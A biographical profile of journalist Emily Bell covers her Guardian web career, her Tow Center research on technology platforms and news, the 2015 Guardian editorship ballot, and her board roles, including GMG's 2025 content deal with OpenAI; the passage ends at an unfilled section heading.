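# Emily Bell: a career from the Observer and the Guardian's websites to Columbia's Tow Center

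## Business reporting and the Guardian's websites, 1987 to 2010

Emily Bell is a British journalist who ran the Guardian's websites for most of the 2000s. Since 2010 she has directed the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia Journalism School in New York. People take her views on artificial intelligence and news seriously largely because she ran a big news site while Google and Facebook were taking over much of the work of finding readers and selling advertising, and she has studied the results ever since.

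### Who owns the Guardian

Bell spent two decades inside one newspaper group, and its unusual ownership explains much of what she could do there. The group belongs to the Scott Trust, which began as a trust in 1936, is now a limited company, and exists to protect the Guardian's independence. The Scott Trust's *Strategic Report for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) lists its two main businesses as Guardian Media Group (GMG), which publishes the Guardian, and an endowment company, which invests the money that covers the Guardian's losses. The Scott Trust is GMG's only shareholder, so GMG has no outside investors expecting a dividend.

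In Bell's time, Guardian Media Group owned Guardian Newspapers Limited, later renamed Guardian News & Media, which employed the journalists and produced the papers. These included the Observer, a Sunday paper that the group bought in 1993 and sold to Tortoise Media in April 2025.

### Trade magazines and the Observer

Bell graduated in law from Christ Church, Oxford, in 1987 and went straight into trade journalism. According to the trade magazine Press Gazette, her first job was a traineeship with International Thomson Business Publishing. In Riptide's *Emily Bell*, a 2014 interview for an oral history of journalism and digital technology, she recalled working on Big Farm Weekly. She moved to Campaign, the British advertising magazine, in 1988 and to the Observer in 1990 as a reporter on media companies. There she became media business editor, deputy business editor and then business editor.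 The last promotion is usually dated to 1998, though Press Gazette gives 1997. PR Week had profiled her as business editor by December 1998.

It was a good beat to have in the 1990s, when North American cable companies were digging up British roads to lay fibre and Rupert Murdoch's satellite service was competing for the same households. British Telecom, by then a private company, faced pressure to open the "local loop", the last stretch of wire into each home, to its rivals. Bell told Riptide that, apart from a handful of specialist papers, the British press hardly covered any of this. "All I ever wanted to do was be a TV critic," she said, but the work made her an expert on cable technology and broadcasting regulation.

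In *Media*, an Observer article of 9 April 2000, Henderson and Bell (2000) previewed the auction of television rights to football as if it were a cup tie. BSkyB, the satellite broadcaster, was playing the terrestrial channels, with "Bill Gates and his pals in the cable industry" on the substitutes' bench. Microsoft had been buying into British cable companies. It is unclear which of the two wrote the joke, but the article's focus on who controls the route into people's homes matches Bell's descriptions of her reporting in those years.

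She pursued that interest on the American West Coast from the mid-1990s, where she had to learn from companies such as Cisco what a router was. She also went to Seattle for the launch of Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser. She places the trip in 1994, although Microsoft did not release the browser until August 1995. A manager there introduced himself as head of the division that Gates had said Microsoft would never have, because the internet would not affect its business. She estimates that about three people at the Guardian were thinking about the internet at the time. She came away believing that journalism's response to it was inadequate.

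Bell told Riptide that journalists who cover the media from London, herself included, get too close to their sources. On that beat, she said, "you end up knowing everybody", from the minister to the director-general of the BBC.

### From MediaGuardian to the boardroom

In June 2000 the Guardian put Bell in charge of MediaGuardian.co.uk, a new website about the media industry. She recalled in a talk at Harvard that when she told people she was going to work on the web, they thought the paper had sacked her (Nieman Lab, *Of the web, not on it*, 2011).

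Biographies often call her the site's founder, as Laura Oliver did for Journalism.co.uk in 2010, but she did not launch it alone. Janine Gibson, who was editing the Guardian's established MediaGuardian section in 2000, helped launch the website as a spin-off, according to the Online News Association's *Janine Gibson*. Bell also did not found Guardian Unlimited, the network of Guardian websites that later became guardian.co.uk, although her job title in the ScienceWriters meeting's *Emily Bell*, a 2010 conference biography, suggests she did. The Guardian launched its site under that name in 1999, according to Press Gazette's timeline. The Media Leader's *Guardian Unlimited Appoints New Head* reported that Simon Waldman, who had edited the websites, was taking over the whole operation, including its commercial side.

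Bell became editor-in-chief of Guardian Unlimited in 2001, most likely in February. The PR Week story usually cited for the month, about the previous editor's resignation, is dated 1 December 2001 online, but this appears to be an archiving error. Two pieces of evidence support the earlier date, though neither is conclusive. Press Gazette wrote in September 2006 that Bell had edited the site for six years, which fits February 2001 better than December. Her memory of 12 September 2001 also suggests that she was already responsible for the site. She and her colleagues had worked through the night to keep the servers up, and she was going through the traffic logs and the inbox.

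Those logs changed her idea of the job. Guardian Unlimited still kept newspaper hours. Staff came in at nine and left at seven or eight, and a night shift then uploaded the next day's paper. But the site was now drawing readers in the United States and the Middle East, which nobody at the Guardian had planned. Americans wrote in to complain that they could not get this kind of coverage of Middle Eastern politics at home.

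By September 2006 the site had an audited 13.1 million unique users a month, the most of any British newspaper website. The company made Bell director of digital content and gave her a seat on the board of Guardian Newspapers Limited, where she was one of four journalists among 13 directors. She replaced Waldman, who had moved to the board of the parent company, GMG.

### Who built what

According to the Columbia biography that Riptide reprints, Bell "led the web team in pioneering live blogging", along with multimedia formats, data and social media. Her own accounts give colleagues more credit than most of the biographies do, and they make it possible to distinguish some of her contributions from theirs.

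Much of the work depended on what Bell described at Harvard as separating form from content. Readers never saw this change. In an older publishing system, a story belongs to one page. If its text, headline and subject labels are stored in a database instead, software can place the story on a section front, a topic page or a phone screen, or send it out in a feed. Bell said that this had come to seem obvious but was close to revolutionary at the time. She gives much of the credit for the Guardian's online success to Stephen Dunn, its chief technical strategist. Dunn also supplied the slogan she put on her slides for years, that the Guardian should be "of the web", not just on it. He told her that he had taken it from somebody else. For Bell, the slogan meant reorganising the newsroom's work to follow the habits of the open web, such as answering readers.

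A live blog is a single page that a journalist updates during an event. Each entry shows the time and may contain a few lines of reporting, a link to another outlet or a message from a reader. Readers can see how the known facts change, including any corrections. The Guardian's sports writers were covering football minute by minute and cricket over by over before the news desks adopted the format, and Andrew Sparrow made it the standard way to follow a day in British politics. *Emily Bell*, a 2013 speaker biography from the Online News Association, credits her with developing live blogging "as key tool for journalism", which is fair if it means that she spread the format as an editor rather than invented it.

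Bell was also the executive in charge of the Guardian's podcasts and data journalism, though other people designed them. The early podcast hit was The Ricky Gervais Show, which the comedian made with Stephen Merchant and Karl Pilkington. Guardian Unlimited gave it away from December 2005. From 2009, Simon Rogers ran the Datablog, which published the figures behind stories as spreadsheets so that readers could check them or find something new. In June of that year, the developer Simon Willison built a tool that let thousands of readers sort through scanned expenses claims by members of parliament and flag the ones that deserved a reporter's attention.

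Her part in Comment is Free is clearer. The section opened in March 2006 and took its name from a line by C.P. Scott, the Guardian's most famous editor. It published the paper's columnists alongside many more outside contributors, some of them amateurs, and let readers reply underneath. Nieman Lab credits Bell with creating it. Bell told the Harvard audience that she "stole it directly from Arianna Huffington", whose news site used the unlimited space of the web in the same way, and she told Riptide that Georgina Henry launched it. Bell claims credit for insisting on comments. She remembers the first week of unmoderated comments as terrifying and exhilarating, and has admitted that she and her colleagues did not quite understand what they had done. She also joked that some Guardian columnists would like to see her in prison for it, and wondered aloud whether it was "such a great piece of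 legacy".

Bell's own summary of the decade is more modest than her biographies. She described the Guardian as very innovative for a publisher but not by the standards of the web. When she left for Columbia in the summer of 2010, Alan Rusbridger, the Guardian's editor-in-chief, praised her for "helping create" the website, in a statement carried by InPublishing's *Guardian's Emily Bell heads for New York*. Gibson, who had been editing the site under her, became responsible for all the company's digital output, Press Gazette reported.

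According to Columbia Journalism School's *Emily Bell*, the Guardian's website won the Webby Award for a newspaper website in 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009, and Website of the Year at the British Press Awards in 2006, 2008 and 2009.

Estimates of the site's readership vary. The ScienceWriters biography puts the international online audience it built under Bell at about 37 million. Oliver, writing as her departure became public in April 2010, cited the latest audit's figure of more than 30 million. Four years later, Bell said that the Guardian had gone from one million users to 50 million, with two-thirds of the traffic from outside Britain. Monthly audiences vary with the news, and a "unique user" in such counts is closer to a browser than to a person, so somebody who read the Guardian at work and at home could be counted twice. Even on the lowest figure, the audience had more than doubled since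 2006.

### Free or paid

All those readers had free access, a policy that was contested by 2010. The Financial Times had been limiting free articles since 2007. Murdoch put The Times behind a paywall in July 2010, the month Bell left. He had argued that a newspaper that gives away its reporting destroys its means of producing it. Advertising had paid for much of the printed press, but online, advertisers were spending their money elsewhere.

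In about 2005 or 2006, Bell attended a closed meeting in Oxford where a Google executive told news executives that his company had eaten their lunch and destroyed the supply line as well. Afterwards a companion consoled himself that Google was not really in their business. Bell thought that it was, and that it was better than they were at finding information and putting it in front of people. She has also conceded to Riptide that the Guardian "consistently under-forecasted audiences" and that its revenue forecasts were too high.

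She supported openness mainly because it served the Guardian's purpose. At Harvard, she described the strategy as applying Scott's principles to a network, and said "we're about reaching as many people as possible in the world". She considered comment and conversation part of the journalism, because reporters who want to side with people without power have to hear from people outside their own institution. She also noted that the two most successful British news outlets online, the BBC and the Guardian, didn't answer to shareholders, which gave staff more room to experiment and fail. That explains how the Guardian could afford to be open for a while, but not where the money would eventually come from.

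For some years there seemed to be no answer. In Guardian Media Group's *Annual report 2024/25*, Ole Jacob Sunde, who chairs the Scott Trust, recalls that ten years earlier the company was spending £85m more than its income, and that the Guardian as it now is might not exist had that continued. The company reduced its losses and began asking readers for voluntary contributions, a scheme it developed after Bell had left. The company broke even in 2019.

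GMG's recent accounts are much better than a sceptic of the free model would have predicted in 2010. In the year to March 2025 it had 1.3 million recurring digital supporters and took £107.3m from digital readers, according to InPublishing's *The Guardian Media Group publishes 2024/25 statutory accounts*. Print and online advertising brought in £64m. The operating business still paid out £24.3m more than it received, down from £36.5m the year before. For the year to March 2026, Ponsford (2026), in *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation*, reported 1.4 million supporters, £126m from digital readers and a further fall in losses. Digital reader revenue had risen by more than 40% in two years.

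The American figures are the most relevant to Bell's argument about reach. About 500,000 of the 1.4 million supporters live in the United States, and revenue there grew by 14% in 2025/26 while revenue in Britain slipped, partly because of the sale of the Observer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that reader donations make up 70.7% of the US operation's income. A paywall in 2001 would have turned away many of the Americans who found the site that September, and the Guardian probably could not have built a donor base in the United States without first offering years of free reading.

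Publishers that charge readers can report bigger figures. The Financial Times had record revenue of £566m in 2025 and around 3.5 million people paying for its content and events (Tobitt, 2026, *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025*). The Economist reached a record 1.25 million subscriptions while increasing its operating profit (InPublishing, 2025, *The Economist Group publishes annual report*). Neither needs an endowment to cover a yearly loss. However, both sell business and financial coverage that some readers need for work and can charge to an employer, so they are an imperfect test of what a general newspaper would earn behind a paywall.

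The two models have also moved closer together. Most of the Guardian's journalism is still free online, but Ponsford (2025), in *Guardian reports bumper year for digital reader revenue*, described tiers starting at £4 a month for support alone, while readers who pay £12 a month are spared the pop-up appeals. Press Gazette noted that paying subscribers can also get ad-free reading and unlimited stories in the app. Anna Bateson, GMG's chief executive, told Axios that most US donations recur, which makes them much like subscriptions.

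The endowment is the part that other publishers cannot copy. It stood at £1.25bn in March 2025, so that year's £24.3m outflow was about 2% of it, which a well-run fund can sustain more or less indefinitely. By March 2026 the fund had grown to £1.35bn. Much of the money came from GMG's 2014 sale of its stake in the company behind Auto Trader, a used-car marketplace.

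## The Tow Center and the argument about technology platforms, 2010 to 2022

In February 2008 the Tow Foundation, the family charity of the cable television entrepreneur Leonard Tow, pledged $5m for a centre for digital journalism at Columbia, provided that the university's journalism school raised the rest of the money. The school announced in January 2010 that it had done so, and in April it named Bell as the centre's first director. She started in late July, according to Poynter's *Guardian's Bell named director of Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism*. The centre officially opened on 19 October, according to History of Information's *Columbia University Opens the Tow Center for Digital Journalism*.

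Columbia's own pages give different founding dates because they count from different events. Columbia Journalism School's *Pioneering Digital Journalist and Professor Emily Bell Named Inaugural Leonard Tow Professor* (2020) uses 2008, the year of the pledge. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *Who We Are* uses 2010, the year the centre got a director and opened. The funding figures also differ. Oliver reported $10m in backing, while Columbia Magazine's *Guardian Exec Emily Bell to Lead New Digital Journalism Center* lists $5m from the foundation and $10m in other gifts. The magazine's total of $15m is probably right, since it separates the two amounts, though some reports at the time counted the pledge as part of the $10m.

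### What the centre does and who pays for it

The centre's staff and fellows study how technology changes the reporting, distribution and funding of news. They had completed more than 75 projects by August 2020. The centre also pays academics and working journalists elsewhere to do research, and its *Tow Center News and Announcements* for the winter of 2020/21 included a call for proposals. It helps to oversee a double master's degree in journalism and computer science with Columbia's engineering school. Its events bring editors together with people from the technology companies. At a 2015 conference, the Facebook manager in charge of a new publishing format called Facebook's users "our readers".

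Besides the Tow Foundation, the centre's funders have included the MacArthur, Open Society and Newmark foundations. The Knight Foundation helped to pay for its work on platforms, the technology companies whose services people use to find and read news. Neither Google nor Facebook appears among the funders that Columbia named in 2020 or those that Bell thanked in her 2017 report on platforms, but Columbia named only some of the centre's funders, so money from a platform can't be ruled out. Some technology money did reach the centre through the philanthropy of Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist, a website that took much of the classified advertising business from newspapers. His best-documented gift to the school, $10m, went to a separate centre for journalism ethics and security, according to Digital Media Net's *Craig Newmark Philanthropies Invests $15M to Strengthen Journalism Ethics*.

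### "Post-industrial" journalism

The centre's best-known early publication is *Post-Industrial Journalism*, which Bell wrote with the media scholars C.W. Anderson and Clay Shirky and which was published in November 2012. They based it mainly on interviews and called it "more an essay than a piece of testable scholarship" (quoted in Annenberg Library, *Post-Industrial Journalism*, 2013).

Their argument starts with the point that American readers had never paid the full cost of their news. Advertisers had covered much of it since the 1830s, mostly without meaning to. A shoe company did not care whether a newspaper kept its Washington bureau open, but it had to buy space from a publisher that did, because it had few other ways to reach customers. The internet gave advertisers many more ways, and once social networks could sell advertising next to people's conversations, space became almost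 unlimited and prices fell. Untargeted web advertising cost about 60 cents for every thousand people it reached, so a specialist site that charged $12 per thousand had to be some 20 times as effective to be worth the price.

The web also broke up the newspaper's bundle of stories. People used to pick up a paper for one story and read the others because they were there. Links and feeds made it easy to find a better story elsewhere. *Post-Industrial Journalism* argued that an industry depends on companies working in similar ways and on outsiders being unable to compete with them. It concluded that neither condition still held, so "there is no such thing as the news industry anymore".

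They expected no other income to replace the lost advertising within three to five years, so they saw cuts as unavoidable and asked how newsrooms could make them without simply doing less. They compared newsrooms with companies that, by the 1980s, had spent two decades investing heavily in computers. Those that added computers to their old routines saw no obvious gain, while a few that also changed the routines became much more productive. They took the word "post-industrial" from the writer Doc Searls and used it to describe a newsroom that no longer has to organise its work around a printing press.

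In practice, this meant leaving work to others who did it better. When the US Supreme Court ruled on President Obama's health care law in June 2012, CNN wrongly reported that the court had rejected the law's central requirement that people buy insurance. SCOTUSblog, a specialist site founded by two lawyers, reported the ruling correctly and had close to a million visitors within 15 minutes. The essay advised newsrooms to form partnerships, use public data and get raw material from witnesses, crowds and software. Journalists would then spend less time on first accounts, which a passer-by with a phone could often supply, and more on checking and explaining them. They would need to know a subject in depth, handle statistics, read their own audience figures and understand what code can do, even if they never wrote any.

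The forecast about reader payments has proved the least accurate. Anderson, Bell and Shirky wrote that subscriptions and other direct fees had "either failed or underperformed", and they treated the New York Times as a special case. The Guardian now earns more from its digital readers than from advertising. They were more accurate about local news, which they expected to decline most in small and midsize cities without a daily paper.

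They treated platforms mainly as useful tools, and called Twitter arguably the best new one for journalists since the telephone. But they also noted that PayPal and an arm of Amazon had cut off WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, and that Apple had rejected an app that mapped American drone strikes.

### Two lectures on the free press

By 2014 Bell had made these worries about platforms her main subject. In *Silicon Valley and Journalism*, the text of her November 2014 Reuters Memorial Lecture at Oxford, Bell (2015) argued that the press had lost control of how stories reach people. Facebook ranked the posts each user saw with a secret formula that it could change without notice. Bell considered every such change an editorial decision, whatever the engineers called it. Lees (2014), in *Silicon Valley and Journalism*, reported that her audience included people from Google, Twitter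 and Facebook.

Her most concrete evidence came from Ferguson, Missouri, where a police officer had shot dead Michael Brown, an unarmed young black man, that summer. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci noticed that her feed on Twitter, which did not yet filter posts, was full of the protests. Her Facebook feed showed the ice bucket challenge, a charity stunt, and stories about Ferguson appeared there only later. One person's feed proves little, but the journalist John McDermott found a similar pattern in a wider comparison, which Bell cited in 2017. Publishers had put out far more stories about Ferguson than about the ice bucket challenge, but Facebook sent far fewer readers to the Ferguson stories.

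Bell also described two experiments on Facebook's users. One altered the feeds of 700,000 people for a week to see whether this changed their mood, and the other found that voting prompts raised turnout in 2010. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain had asked what would happen if Facebook prompted only one party's supporters. Bell was concerned that the company would not have to tell anyone if it did this, though she had no evidence that it had.

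Bell wanted journalists to build their own publishing tools and to press for regulation of the platforms' monopoly power and secrecy, which she thought mattered more than the copyright disputes publishers had been pursuing. She said the most achievable remedy was to cover technology companies as seriously as Parliament.

In January 2015 Bell gave the Hugh Cudlipp Lecture at the London College of Communication (Carney, 2015, *Emily Bell's 2015 Hugh Cudlipp Lecture in full*). She said the platforms "ARE the free press" and complained that they had taken over its functions without its duties. Jordi Mir and Ramsey Orta had each done a reporter's work without an editor or a lawyer to support them. Mir, a Parisian, filmed gunmen killing a policeman during the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. He posted the film on Facebook by reflex and removed it after about ten minutes, but somebody had already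 copied it to YouTube, and he saw it on television within the hour. In New York, Orta filmed police restraining Eric Garner, who died. Police later arrested Orta on gun charges, and he said they had targeted him because of the film.

The Guardian had also just reported that Google gave the FBI private emails of WikiLeaks staff and took nearly three years to tell them. Bell accepted that a warrant obliged Google to hand over the emails, but she said its silence showed either a failure to understand free speech or "naked dishonesty" (Ponsford, *Google's secret release of Wikileaks emails to FBI suggests 'naked dishonesty'*). She did not discuss whether a court had forbidden Google to disclose the warrant, as courts can do.

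She proposed a gentler remedy than she had the year before. She wanted newsrooms to hire more people who understood technology, platforms to hire more people who understood news, and the two to talk to each other. She was still hopeful, and cited BuzzFeed as a news company that was growing by adapting to social media.

"Journalism After Snowden", one of two long projects that Bell led at the centre, already dealt with the protection of sources. Edward Snowden's leak of secret files from the US National Security Agency had shown how exposed reporters were when they used services such as Gmail and Skype. The project's talks and research led to a book of the same name in 2017, which Bell edited with the media scholar Taylor Owen and others. Publishers also bore some blame. In one talk, Ethan Zuckerman of MIT used the Guardian's own website to show more than 50 companies tracking a reader.

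### Facebook and the publishers

Bell was gloomier by March 2016. *Facebook is eating the world* (2016) is the text of a speech she gave at Cambridge, published in Columbia Journalism Review, which also publishes much of the centre's research. She explained the shift in power to platforms by the way people used their phones. People had about 25 apps but used only four or five a day, and spent most of their app time on social media. The longer an app kept them, the more its owner learned about them and the more it could charge advertisers. Platforms therefore wanted whole stories inside their apps, instead of links that sent people away.

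Facebook's version of this was Instant Articles, which loaded quickly and never took readers to the publisher's site. Publishers told Bell that it brought them three or four times their usual traffic. Those who stayed out faced a new problem because Apple had begun to allow ad-blocking software on the iPhone. Bell saw three options for commercial publishers: giving more stories to the platforms, finding income that did not depend on a huge audience, such as subscriptions, or making advertising that looked like editorial content. She called for regulation to secure equal access to these networks and openness about how they treat speech. She also thought news would probably stop being profitable unless platforms passed back much more money.

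Bell predicted that posting stories directly to platforms would become "the rule rather than the exception". A year later, she and Owen could check this against data from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *The Platform Press* (2017). The report drew on more than 70 interviews, two private discussions and counts of what publishers posted in four separate weeks. The last count, in February 2017, covered 14 American news outlets. The researchers counted links separately from "native" posts, which people read or watch entirely on the platform.

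| Outlet, week of 6 February 2017 | Posts on platforms | Native share |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 2,811 | 59% |
| The Huffington Post | 1,655 | 66% |
| The New York Times | 1,673 | 16% |

The prediction was about half right. The Huffington Post relied on advertising revenue, which it could earn anywhere, while the New York Times needed people to visit its site and subscribe. The Times had tried Instant Articles and stopped using them. Yet the Washington Post, which also sold subscriptions, used the format for 96% of the links it posted on Facebook. The counts cover what publishers supplied, but not how many people read it or what it earned. All 14 outlets were national or big-city publications, so the evidence about smaller publishers comes from the interviews.

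Bell and Owen concluded that platforms had become publishers and were shaping journalism as well as delivering it. By the end of 2016 Facebook supplied 45% of the visits that news sites received from elsewhere on the web, and Google 31%. An industry survey found that the two companies had taken 90% of the growth in digital advertising in 2015. Bell and Owen called on platforms to be open about how they select news and to accept that they must make editorial decisions. They also raised the possibility of antitrust cases and of a public intervention as large as the founding of the BBC, though they thought it more realistic for the platforms to pay for such a venture.

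Facebook Live shows how one platform's decision could alter a publisher's income. In March 2016 Facebook began to favour live video in its users' feeds. In April, 807,000 people watched simultaneously as two BuzzFeed employees put rubber bands round a watermelon until it burst. By June Facebook had agreed to pay 140 publishers and other video makers more than $50m, an average of about $360,000 each, though the Tow Center's researchers put the largest payments to news organisations at $5m.

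The payments stopped at the end of 2016. Facebook now wanted longer videos, and offered publishers 55% of the revenue from advertisements that could start only 90 seconds into a video. Newsrooms that had hired people to make live video lost a guaranteed fee and got an unknown amount of advertising revenue instead, and video cost more to make than text. Bell and Owen did not give any individual publisher's costs, so it is impossible to tell which publishers lost money overall.

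### Did publishers bring it on themselves?

Bell had heard the best reply to her argument years earlier, at the Oxford meeting with technology executives. According to her 2014 lecture, the man from the search company said that his company had listened to what users and advertisers wanted and media companies had not, "and as a result you lost".

In the 2017 report, Mark Thompson, then chief executive of the New York Times Company, said he thought the underlying problem was the internet. In his view, publishers had always been wrong to expect online advertising to pay for good newsrooms, and they needed paying customers. But in a survey by the publishers' own trade body, the average company got $7.7m from the platforms, or 14% of its revenue, up from nothing two years before, though this left out the extra costs. Some newcomers, such as the Philadelphia local news site Billy Penn, depended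 on the platforms to find any audience at all. Billy Penn earned most of its income from events.

Bell conceded much of this. She said in 2014 that journalists had lacked the technical knowledge to see what was coming and that their companies had been too slow to change. In 2016 she wrote that publishers "had it coming" over ad blockers, because they had loaded their pages with advertising nobody wanted. But she did not accept that all publishers had a free choice. Big brands had the resources to experiment and withdraw. David Skok, who had worked for the Boston Globe and the Toronto Star, told her team, "We simply don't have a choice." Snapchat let only selected publishers into its news section.

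She and Owen also asked how, even if platforms paid well, journalists could hold them to account while relying on them for readers and income.

Thompson had the stronger argument about revenue. Publishers with paying readers could stop using Instant Articles, and the Guardian's later recovery also came from its readers' money. Bell exaggerated when she told Columbia Journalism Review that Facebook "effectively decides which media outlets survive and which don't". But her criticism of platforms' secrecy about how they rank news still stood, because subscriptions do nothing to reveal what a platform shows people who don't subscribe to anything.

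In August 2020 Bell became the first Leonard Tow Professor of Journalism, a chair that comes with the directorship of the centre. The Tow Foundation funded the chair with a grant, according to its *Columbia University Graduate School of Journalism*. Income from an invested gift supports an endowed chair, so future directors should have less need to raise their own salaries from outside donors, including the companies they study.

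## The Guardian column and board seats, 2010 to 2026

After leaving the Guardian's staff in 2010, Bell kept writing for it from New York. She joined the board of its owner, the Scott Trust, in January 2013 and applied to be the paper's editor in 2015. In March 2026 she was a director of GMG, the company that publishes the Guardian. She therefore studies publishers' dealings with technology companies as an academic while helping to govern a publisher that has signed agreements with some of those companies.

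### Writing for the Guardian and CJR

An Online News Association profile from Bell's years on the Scott Trust describes her as a regular writer for both the Guardian and CJR. She was still writing for the Guardian in 2023, when it published her column about ChatGPT.

By early 2026 she was writing about the same subjects in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), which published two of her columns within a few weeks of each other. In the first, she argued that publishers needed a different kind of agreement with technology companies from the "partnership" schemes of the past. In the second, *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026), she welcomed SPUR, a new alliance of British publishers. CJR seems to have become her main outlet, though she may still be writing for the Guardian.

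For almost nine years she was both a contributor to the Guardian and a member of the board that chooses its editor.

### What a Scott Trust director does

The Scott Trust appointed Bell and Alex Graham, the founder of the television production company Wall to Wall, at the same time. Liz Forgan, who then chaired the trust, wanted their help as the media changed rapidly. Bell said that the trust's role in protecting the Guardian was "more critical now than ever", according to InPublishing's *Appointments to the Scott Trust*.

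The directors' most important decision is who edits the Guardian. According to Guardian Media Group's *Corporate governance* statement for 2020/21, the trust has sole responsibility for that appointment. It also appoints the group's chair, manages the endowment and approves major investments, but it doesn't run the business. The Scott Trust's *Governance Framework* (2025) still quotes C.P. Scott's rule that the editor and the business manager should march hand in hand, with the editor "just an inch or two in advance".

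By custom, one director is a Guardian journalist, whom the other directors choose after consulting the staff, and one is a member of the Scott family. Five directors hold the trust's shares equally, but the articles of association bar them from profiting from those shares. Directors do receive a fee, which was £14,000 for most of them in 2021/22, according to the Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2022), and Bell received £9,000 for the part of the year she served.

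A director normally serves five years, and the trust can extend that by up to five more after a review. Bell served eight years and ten months.

### The 2015 contest for the editorship

Bell stood for editor. In December 2014 Alan Rusbridger announced that he would step down the following summer after 20 years, and the trust advertised the job openly for the first time. The Guardian's *Guardian and Observer journalists to get vote on next editor-in-chief* (2014) set out the process. Headhunters would sift the applications, and a committee of four trustees would choose up to five candidates. Those candidates could enter a staff ballot run by the National Union of Journalists or keep their names private. The winner of the ballot was guaranteed a place on the final shortlist, but the trust could appoint someone else.

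Forgan admitted she was "ambivalent" about the ballot. She thought it a good way to measure support for the candidates but "very divisive" in a newsroom that still had a paper to produce. It also put off outsiders who didn't want their employers to know they had applied. She argued mainly that the trust should decide because its directors had to think about the Guardian's long-term future as well as the wishes of its current journalists.

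Four of the 26 applicants went on the ballot. Each wrote a 1,000-word statement, and *Guardian editor candidates face journalists in election hustings* (Ponsford, 2015) published extracts. Bell's statement was largely about how the Guardian was run. She promised to cut her own pay and that of other senior staff, publish pay structures, reconsider bonuses and advertise every job. She argued that these steps were particularly important for an organisation starting to ask readers and foundations for direct support. That was a change from *Post-Industrial Journalism*, which had dismissed most forms of reader payment. She also wanted more journalists who could work with data, and thorough training in digital security.

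Her rivals gave more space to what the Guardian should cover and where. Janine Gibson and Katharine Viner both wanted more reporters abroad. Gibson also wanted a less London-centred paper, and Viner wanted more "warmth and fun". Wolfgang Blau, the director of digital strategy, saw a long future for the weekly papers and the Saturday Guardian. He was less sure about the Monday to Friday edition, but said there was no financial case for closing it within three to five years.

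The Guardian's *Katharine Viner wins staff ballot for Guardian editor* (2015) reported the result on 5 March. All core editorial staff could vote, including regular freelancers and people outside the union, and 87% of the 964 eligible voters did.

| Candidate | Post at the time | First-choice votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katharine Viner | Editor-in-chief, Guardian US | 438 | 53% |
| Emily Bell | Director, Tow Center | 188 | 23% |
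| Janine Gibson | Editor-in-chief, theguardian.com | 175 | 21% |
| Wolfgang Blau | Director of digital strategy | 29 | 3% |

Voters ranked the candidates, but Viner had more than half of the first-choice votes, so the lower rankings made no difference. Bell had been away from the staff for nearly five years and came second, only 13 votes ahead of Gibson, who had succeeded her in 2010.

The trust appointed Viner later that month, and she became the Guardian's first female editor. According to the New Statesman, her closest competitor was Ian Katz, a former Guardian deputy editor who was then editing the BBC current affairs programme Newsnight. Katz had not been on the ballot. He and Viner were the final two, so Bell did not reach the last stage.

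Bell was a director of the trust making the appointment, and how the trust dealt with that is only partly clear. She was not on the shortlisting committee, which was made up of Forgan, Graham, the former Observer editor Will Hutton and the Observer's economics editor, Heather Stewart. But the trust had named the committee before the job was advertised, so her absence from it doesn't show that she had stepped aside. The Guardian reported that Rusbridger, who was also a trustee, would have no vote on his successor. It also reported in March that Bell was a trustee, but when it covered the ballot it did not say whether she would withdraw from the interviews and the final decision.

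Bell kept her seat on the Scott Trust. The trust's 2015 accounts list her as a director, and she was still on the board when it announced seven new members later that year, according to InPublishing's *New appointments to The Scott Trust*. She spent the next six years as a trustee overseeing the editor who had beaten her to the job.

### From the trust to the GMG board

Bell moved from the Scott Trust to the GMG board on 10 November 2021 (Scott Trust, *Corporate governance*, 2022), after a seven-month review of how the two boards divided their work. The review concluded that the old structure no longer suited the business, because digital readers had become the largest source of income (Scott Trust, 2021). GMG's board needed more people who had worked in news, so two trustees with that background, Bell and Mary Ann Sieghart, moved across.

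Her new job was quite different because GMG's board appoints the chief executive, approves the long-term strategy and oversees big decisions about products and technology. Under the 2020/21 rules it also approved significant contracts. Bell had not been a GMG director before, since only the editor and the chief executive then sat on both boards.

Columbia Journalism School's biography of Bell still calls her a trustee of the Scott Trust, but the trust's 2025 list of directors doesn't include her. InPublishing's *Ete Davies joins Guardian Media Group board* (December 2022) and *Trei Brundrett to join Guardian Media Group board* (2023) instead list her as a director of Guardian Media Group (GMG). Endole's company-data page, *Guardian Media Group Plc*, listed her as a current director in late 2025. GMG's non-executive directors serve renewable three-year terms, so the company must have renewed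 hers at least once.

Columbia's biography also lists advisory roles, without dates. Bell sits on CJR's board of overseers and advises Tamedia, a Swiss media group. She previously chaired the World Economic Forum's advisory council on social media and sat on the national advisory board of Poynter, an American journalism institute. She also served on a commission on information and democracy set up by Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom.

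### GMG's agreement with OpenAI

On 14 February 2025, GMG and OpenAI announced what they called a strategic partnership. OpenAI's ChatGPT can draw on the Guardian's current reporting and archive for its answers, showing users summaries and extracts that credit the Guardian and link to it. Press Gazette reported that GMG gets paid. GMG also agreed to introduce the business version of ChatGPT across the company. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) didn't disclose the price or whether it could use Guardian articles to train its models. Training matters because a publisher can later remove its articles from a search service but can't easily remove them from a model that has already learned from them.

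GMG saw the agreement as a way to protect its journalism and earn money from it. Keith Underwood, its chief financial and operating officer, said the deal reflected the value of the Guardian's intellectual property. The Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to March 2025 mentions "a number of" partnerships with AI companies. It treats AI as one of the group's main risks, because AI companies might take articles without permission and search engines might send fewer readers to the site. The group's defences include licensing deals and blocking unauthorised copying. An internal AI Council sets the strategy and oversees trials of AI tools, which are optional for staff.

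Bell was on GMG's board at the time. Companies House's *GUARDIAN MEDIA GROUP PLC*, the official list of the company's filings, shows no departure for her between September 2022 and March 2026. The agreement may have gone to the board as a significant contract, or the executives may have had the authority to sign it themselves. GMG circulates its board minutes to its directors and the Scott Trust, so an outsider can't tell whether the board voted, or whether Bell supported the deal, opposed it or took no part.

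### Does the board seat compromise her research?

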